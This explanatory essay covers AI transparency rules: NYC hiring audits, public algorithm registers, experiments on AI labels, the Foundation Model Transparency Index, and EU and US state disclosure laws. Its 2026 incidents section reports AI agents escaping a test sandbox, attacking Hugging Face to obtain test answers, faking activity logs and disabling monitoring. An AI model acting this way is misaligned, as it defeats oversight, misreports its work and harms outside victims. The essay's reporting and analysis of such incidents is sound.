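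The study drew mostly on employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. It also began less than four months after the law took effect. But a longer search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every published audit and had found 116 by November 2024, some of them in the same report. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent use software to manage job applications. The law does not cover all such software, so these figures do not measure how many companies are breaking it.

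Gerchick and colleagues also found that an audit can follow the rules and still mislead. If a tool gives scores, the auditor has to report the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a different cut-off. Suppose 624 of the 1,200 men who applied to the retailer score above the median, along with 376 of the 800 women. The auditor would report rates of 52 and 47 percent and an impact ratio of 0.90. At the retailer's actual cut-off for an interview, a score of 50, the ratio would still be 0.70.

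Missing data can also hide a problem. In another invented case, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is exactly 0.80. If ten more women applied without stating their sex and none passed, the true ratio would be 0.73, but the audit would leave them out and still report 0.80.

Combining results from different jobs causes a similar problem. A tool might pass 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women for warehouse jobs and do the reverse for office jobs. With equal numbers of applicants, the combined ratio would be 1.0, even though the ratio for each job is 0.50. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish combined results from results for a single job, and that its worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

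New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed two years of the city's enforcement of the law, up to June 2025, and called it ineffective. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department depends on complaints to find offenders, but applicants who don't know that a program scored them are unlikely to complain. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department.

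The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. These changes would help more with employers that publish a poor audit than with those that have decided the law does not apply to them, unless the department starts asking how the latter use their software.

### Registers of government systems

Public agencies have fewer commercial reasons for secrecy, and some have tried to publish lists of their systems. In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first such city registers. Entries describe what a system is for, what data it uses, roughly how it works and how people supervise it. Amsterdam's first entries covered cameras that checked parked cars, a program that sorted residents' complaints about public spaces and another that helped investigate illegal holiday lets.

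Each city's register began with only a few systems. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had studied digital welfare programs, warned that such registers could become "ethics theater" by presenting contentious technology as an ordinary municipal service. One such technology was SyRI, a Dutch government program that looked for likely welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind it, partly because the state had revealed too little for anyone to check how it worked. A voluntary register can easily leave out a program like that. The two cities did show that an agency can publish a readable account of a system without publishing its code, which answers a common objection to disclosure.

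In November 2021, Britain introduced a standard form for describing government algorithms, with a short summary for the public and a longer technical part. In February 2024 it made the form compulsory for central government departments, through policy rather than statute. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee later reported that only 33 completed records had appeared by January 2025. Departments had no strong incentive to publish early, since there was no penalty for a missing record and outsiders did not know which systems lacked one.

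In Canada, a directive that took effect in 2019 requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it automates all or part of an administrative decision. The assessment is a questionnaire that covers, among other things, the people affected, how easily the department could reverse a mistake and where the data came from. The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels. At the higher levels, the department must obtain an outside review and leave the final decision to a person. The department must also publish the completed assessment.

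The Canadian design has a clear advantage over a register that only describes finished systems, because a bad score changes what the department may do. But publication has been patchy. In April 2024 the Canadian Press reported on a research database, compiled under Joanna Redden at Western University, that listed nearly 300 federal uses of AI. The government had published 18 assessments. Many of the 300 uses did not involve decisions about individuals and needed no assessment, but nobody outside government could tell how many. A federal register that opened in November 2025 lists about 400 systems and should make it easier to compare the systems in use with the assessments published.

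New York has the same trouble with its own agencies as with private employers. In a 2026 follow-up review, the comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relies on agencies to report their own tools. It replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, which is some progress, though the list may still be incomplete. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is to assess the tools and take complaints, was due by June. As of August, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced little else.

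### What happens when people learn that AI was used

Legal duties to label AI-made content are based on the assumption that people benefit from knowing AI made it. Experiments suggest that people react to this knowledge, though not always in ways that help them.

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on whether people trust someone who admits to using AI. Students trusted a professor about 16 percent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Clients of a graphic designer and investors in a company that used AI for advertising reacted similarly. Softening the disclosure, even by saying that a person had checked the work, did not remove the effect. Participants seemed to feel that using AI was not quite a legitimate way to do the job. But they trusted people even less when someone else exposed their use of AI.

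Suppose that a designer who admits to using AI loses 16 points of trust, and one who is caught hiding it loses 24. A designer who cares only about trust would do better to keep quiet unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. Voluntary disclosure will therefore come mostly from people who are honest or who expect to get caught. This is an argument for making disclosure compulsory, but also for giving regulators some way to detect hidden use, because a rule would penalise those who obey it if nobody could check compliance.

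Lower trust is not necessarily a harm. If the professor's AI grades badly, students should trust the grades less. But a label doesn't show how good the work is, so people may distrust good and bad work alike. In a 2024 study of nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that participants rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labelled "AI-generated", whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Many participants had assumed that AI wrote the whole article without human help, and the effect largely disappeared when the researchers described a smaller role for AI.

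Labels appear to do even less against persuasion. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as whether to allow drug imports from Canada. Some saw a label attributing it to an expert AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels did not significantly change that shift. People seem to have judged the argument by its content, which is defensible if the argument is sound, but the label would not have protected them from a misleading one.

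Video is more worrying because viewers may treat it as evidence that something happened. In three experiments, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warning viewers that the video was fake reduced its influence, but even some who believed the warning still treated the person as guilty.

Labels may also affect how people judge content without them. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made readers more inclined to believe false headlines without warnings. AI labels could have a similar effect if honest publishers use them and propagandists don't, although these labels indicate content's origin rather than its accuracy.

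These were mostly short online experiments in which the researchers made sure people noticed the label. Someone scrolling through a news feed may overlook it, and people's reactions may fade as AI-made content becomes ordinary. But the results are consistent enough to count against one common justification for Article 50. A visible label is unlikely to do much to stop people from believing false claims or being persuaded by clever arguments, and it may make truthful work seem less credible. A label that describes what AI did, such as translating an interview, should mislead people less than one that only says "AI-generated".

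The case for a notice is stronger when it enables someone to act. A job applicant who learns that a program helped to reject her can ask for her data, demand an explanation and complain to a regulator, whether or not the news makes her trust the employer less. Machine-readable marks could similarly let a newspaper or social network check where a video came from without relying on each viewer's judgment. They help only if they survive copying and editing. A screenshot can remove the hidden data from a picture, and a short passage of text has very little room for a watermark.

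## Large general-purpose models: less disclosure, then disclosure by law, from 2023

Developers of large language models used to voluntarily publish much of the information about what their models learned from and how they were tested. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, for example, OpenAI gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and the share of the training text that came from web pages, books and Wikipedia. In 2023 it stopped giving such details, and other leading developers also became more secretive. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have since required developers to disclose some of this information.

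### What the GPT-4 report left out

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covered the model's test results and limitations, but not its size, the hardware and computing power used to build it, the makeup of its training data or the training method. The report described the data only as publicly available material, such as text from the internet, and material licensed from other companies. OpenAI said it withheld the rest because of competition and the safety implications of such large models.

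Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more as models became more capable. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

OpenAI did publish a system card on GPT-4's risks. It also said it would show further technical details to outsiders of its choosing who could advise on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Google made a similar change two months later, withholding the size of PaLM 2 after giving the size of PaLM (540 billion parameters) in 2022.

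### The pause letter and the reply to it

Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar meeting, published an open letter. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned of an uncontrolled race to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

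The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper behind Gebru's dispute with Google. On 31 March, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major criticised the letter for dwelling on imaginary future minds and ignoring harms that were already happening. They listed worker exploitation, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also thought talk of all-powerful AI helped the companies by exaggerating what their products could do.

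Both sides nonetheless asked for transparency. The letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause, which outsiders could not confirm without knowing who was training which models. It also asked for audits, watermarks and the tracking of large computing facilities. The *Stochastic Parrots* statement called for laws requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and it supported marking synthetic media.

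But the two sides needed different information. An inspector checking compliance with a pause needs records of computing power, while a novelist who suspects a company trained its model on her books needs a list of the data. The laws that followed are divided similarly, with some covering training data and others covering catastrophic risk.

### How the Transparency Index awards points

In October 2023 a team led from Stanford University published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions called indicators. A developer earns one point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough. Notes for each indicator describe what counts as enough and give an example.

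The 2025 edition of the index has 34 indicators on what goes into a model (such as data, labour and energy), 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and effects. It includes concerns from both sides of the 2023 dispute. One indicator covers how much a company pays the people who produce its training data, where they live and what protections they have. Another covers how the company prevents theft of the model.

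For the first edition of the index, the researchers collected what companies had already made public, scored it and sent the scores to the companies, which could contest them. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports instead, and 14 did. This request prompted new disclosure. Wan and colleagues report that the companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounted for much of that year's improvement.

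A high score does not mean a model is safe or that a company's answers are true. A developer could earn a point by reporting that its model had failed a safety test. Every indicator counts equally, so naming a web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it earns as much as publishing the results of a risk evaluation.

### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. But a large part of the fall comes from a change in the companies. Nine appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions:

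| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| **Average** | **55** | **49** |

These nine developers fell by 6 points on average. The index as a whole fell by 17, partly because the five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. Even the 6-point fall isn't a clean comparison, because the researchers rewrote the indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they made several of them harder to meet, so a company could repeat its 2024 disclosures and lose points.

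The researchers also changed how they gathered information again. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six for which the researchers had to compile one. The first group averaged 54 and the second 25. Companies willing to write a report are probably more open anyway, but writing one also gives them a chance to publish new information. Mistral and Anthropic submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of Mistral's 37-point drop.

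Some companies did stop disclosing some information, whatever effect the method had. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it did not disclose either figure or its carbon emissions. Seven of the nine companies in the table scored lower, and the average would be much lower without IBM's 31-point gain. So transparency probably did decline at most of these companies, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

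Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used to train their models, how people use the models and how that use affects the economy. Publishing a model's weights, the parameters that let anyone run it, did not guarantee openness about these subjects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release their models' weights, but their average score was 30.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did better than those that sell to consumers. Wan and colleagues do not prove why, but business customers such as banks can refuse to buy a model without documentation, and consumers seldom ask for it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but gain little by reaching the top. The December 2025 edition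 appears to be the latest.

### What European law requires of model developers

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of "general-purpose AI models", roughly the same category as foundation models, to do four things:

- Keep technical documentation on the model, including how they trained and tested it, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request.
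- Give downstream developers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

Only the last of these guarantees the public any information. The second would help the supplier of a hiring screener, but a rejected applicant has no right to see those documents.

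A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a form for the documentation. The form covers the model's architecture, size, training data, computing power and energy use, among other subjects, and shows which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. A company that signs the Code promises to answer downstream developers' requests within 14 days in normal circumstances and to keep old versions of the form for ten years. The company only has to consider making any of the information public. OpenAI, which signed, can therefore still withhold from the public most of what it left out of the GPT-4 report, but for newer models it must have that information ready for regulators. Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey Article 53.

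The public summary follows a template from the Commission. A developer must name its main public datasets, state whether it used licensed, synthetic or customers' data, and list the top 10 percent of the internet domains it collected from, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. A newspaper can therefore find out whether it was a major source, but a novelist whose work appeared on a minor website may learn nothing. The template is even vaguer about quantity. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes, and the middle one runs from a billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a ten-thousandfold range.

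Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The argument for this exemption is that anyone can inspect an open model, but the scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba suggest that inspecting a model's weights is a poor substitute for being told about its training data.

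The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power only in August 2026, so there is not yet much enforcement to judge. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The American state laws

California has separate laws on training data and catastrophic risk. The training-data law, AB 2013, requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system to post a summary of the datasets behind it. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, roughly how much data they contain, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law applies to systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022.

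The catastrophic-risk law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Most of its duties apply only to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That training threshold is over 160 times the figure AI21 Labs reported in 2024. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about certain incidents and protect whistleblowers.

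New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in March 2026, is very similar. The main differences are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat violations, up to $3 million according to the technology news site AlgeriaTech.

| Law | What the public gets | What others get | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Summary of training content | Documents for authorities and downstream developers | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
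| California AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets | Nothing | None of its own | Since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports to the state, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 |

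AB 2013 has no penalty clause, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices to enforce it. It was the first of these laws to be challenged in court. In December 2025 xAI sued to block it, arguing that the state was forcing the company to speak and to give up trade secrets. xAI failed to get the law suspended, then appealed. The case was before a federal appeals court in the spring of 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

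SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework and then requires the company to follow it. A dispute over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 tested this approach. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not.

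Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company also admitted it had no definitive way to measure how independently a model can work. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The law gives companies a reason to be vague, because a precise promise is easier to break. A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little.

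Neither SB 53 nor the signed version of the RAISE Act requires an outside auditor to check what companies say. Earlier drafts of both did, but legislators removed the requirement, as CSIS, a Washington research institute, records in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of nine laws and proposals. In mid-2026 Illinois adopted a similar law that does require independent audits of large developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

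### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress could pre-empt all these state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI but dropped it. That December, President Trump issued an executive order threatening to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws and calling for a team of government lawyers to challenge such laws in court. The attorney general set up the team on 9 January in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

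An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs either the courts or Congress. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's case against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law the executive order had named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The government argues that making companies prevent unintentional racial and sexual disparities is itself discriminatory. That argument would not work against SB 53, which does not concern discrimination. xAI's own argument about compelled speech is a greater threat to disclosure laws, because they compel companies to disclose information.

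In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would suspend state laws for three years. By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither bill had become law by early November.

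States have been copying one another's laws, which KPMG (2026) thinks could amount to a national standard even if Congress does nothing. OpenAI supports this outcome, which it calls "reverse federalism". The company has good reason to prefer three nearly identical laws to fifty different ones. It also opposed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

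### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of their isolated environment while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. Many people had expected SB 53 to bring this kind of event to light, but the law did not apply to it.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 covers loss of control over a model if someone dies or is injured, which did not happen here. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and these agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs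 outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so the state's reading is debatable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

The public therefore learned about the attack from OpenAI and from the outside investigators it let in, METR and Redwood Research. Their report was detailed and embarrassing to the company. It covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode praised the report but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

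OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later disclosed more incidents. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that OpenAI had published 27 incidents and alleged that it had acknowledged more than 80 to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, the public had heard of at most a third. The rest may have been less serious, but only OpenAI and the investigators can say.

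In May, autonomous agents hijacked a German website, and the incident stayed undisclosed until Reuters linked it to OpenAI months later, according to Mission Local. SB 53 did not cover that incident either. Delay matters most to the victim. If an agent breaks into a hospital's records and the developer waits three months to say so, the hospital can't check the damage or fix the weakness during that time unless it discovers the break-in itself.

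The American laws on AI incidents, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would not clearly help the hospital, because they require reports to state agencies rather than to whoever was harmed. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter, requiring signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but those reports also go to a regulator, the AI Office. The Code also applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover the experimental models among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

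California's lawsuit relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and the total will depend on whether a court counts incidents, misleading statements or the customers who read them. Bonta also wants court orders to change how OpenAI works. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a company spokesman's reply that every major laboratory had run into this problem and that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it.

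The reply has some merit. Bonta used OpenAI's own publications as evidence, including its October report that agents had disabled monitoring. He would have had less evidence against a rival that published nothing. Voluntary disclosure can leave an honest company worse off than a quiet one, just as designers lost clients' trust by admitting that they used AI. American aviation partly solves this problem with a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to it can usually avoid a penalty for that mistake. An AI law could offer similar protection for near misses, provided it did not also excuse companies that ignored them.

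Fortune (2026) noted in August that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 beyond reporting. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says that the state needs to receive enough information on serious incidents, and defends the law as a way to collect evidence before anyone writes stricter rules. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the incident reports.

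### How far secrecy is justified

Competition is a good reason to withhold a training method or a mixture of training data, because rivals could use the details to skip expensive experiments, but it is a poor reason to withhold facts that rivals seldom need, such as the number of incidents. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. That is weak evidence about OpenAI, though, because IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and has fewer secrets that others would want.

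Companies may also keep their training data secret to avoid lawsuits, a motive OpenAI did not mention in 2023. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company that lists its sources makes such lawsuits easier to bring. That is a weak reason to allow this secrecy by law, because people with a claim need the list.

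The security argument is strongest when a disclosure would teach someone how to do harm. A full account of how the agents got into Hugging Face, published before the company had fixed the vulnerability, would have shown others how to break in. Security researchers have long handled this problem by telling the owner of the faulty system at once and publishing the details after a repair. Under this practice, security can justify delaying publication but not the warning to the owner, which a developer can give the same day without informing competitors.

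Another option is to give sensitive facts only to inspectors, as Article 53 does, but the public has to trust people whose work it can rarely see. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. If the Hugging Face attack had met the threshold and stayed out of the news, Californians might have first read about it in that summary, which would not have named the company.
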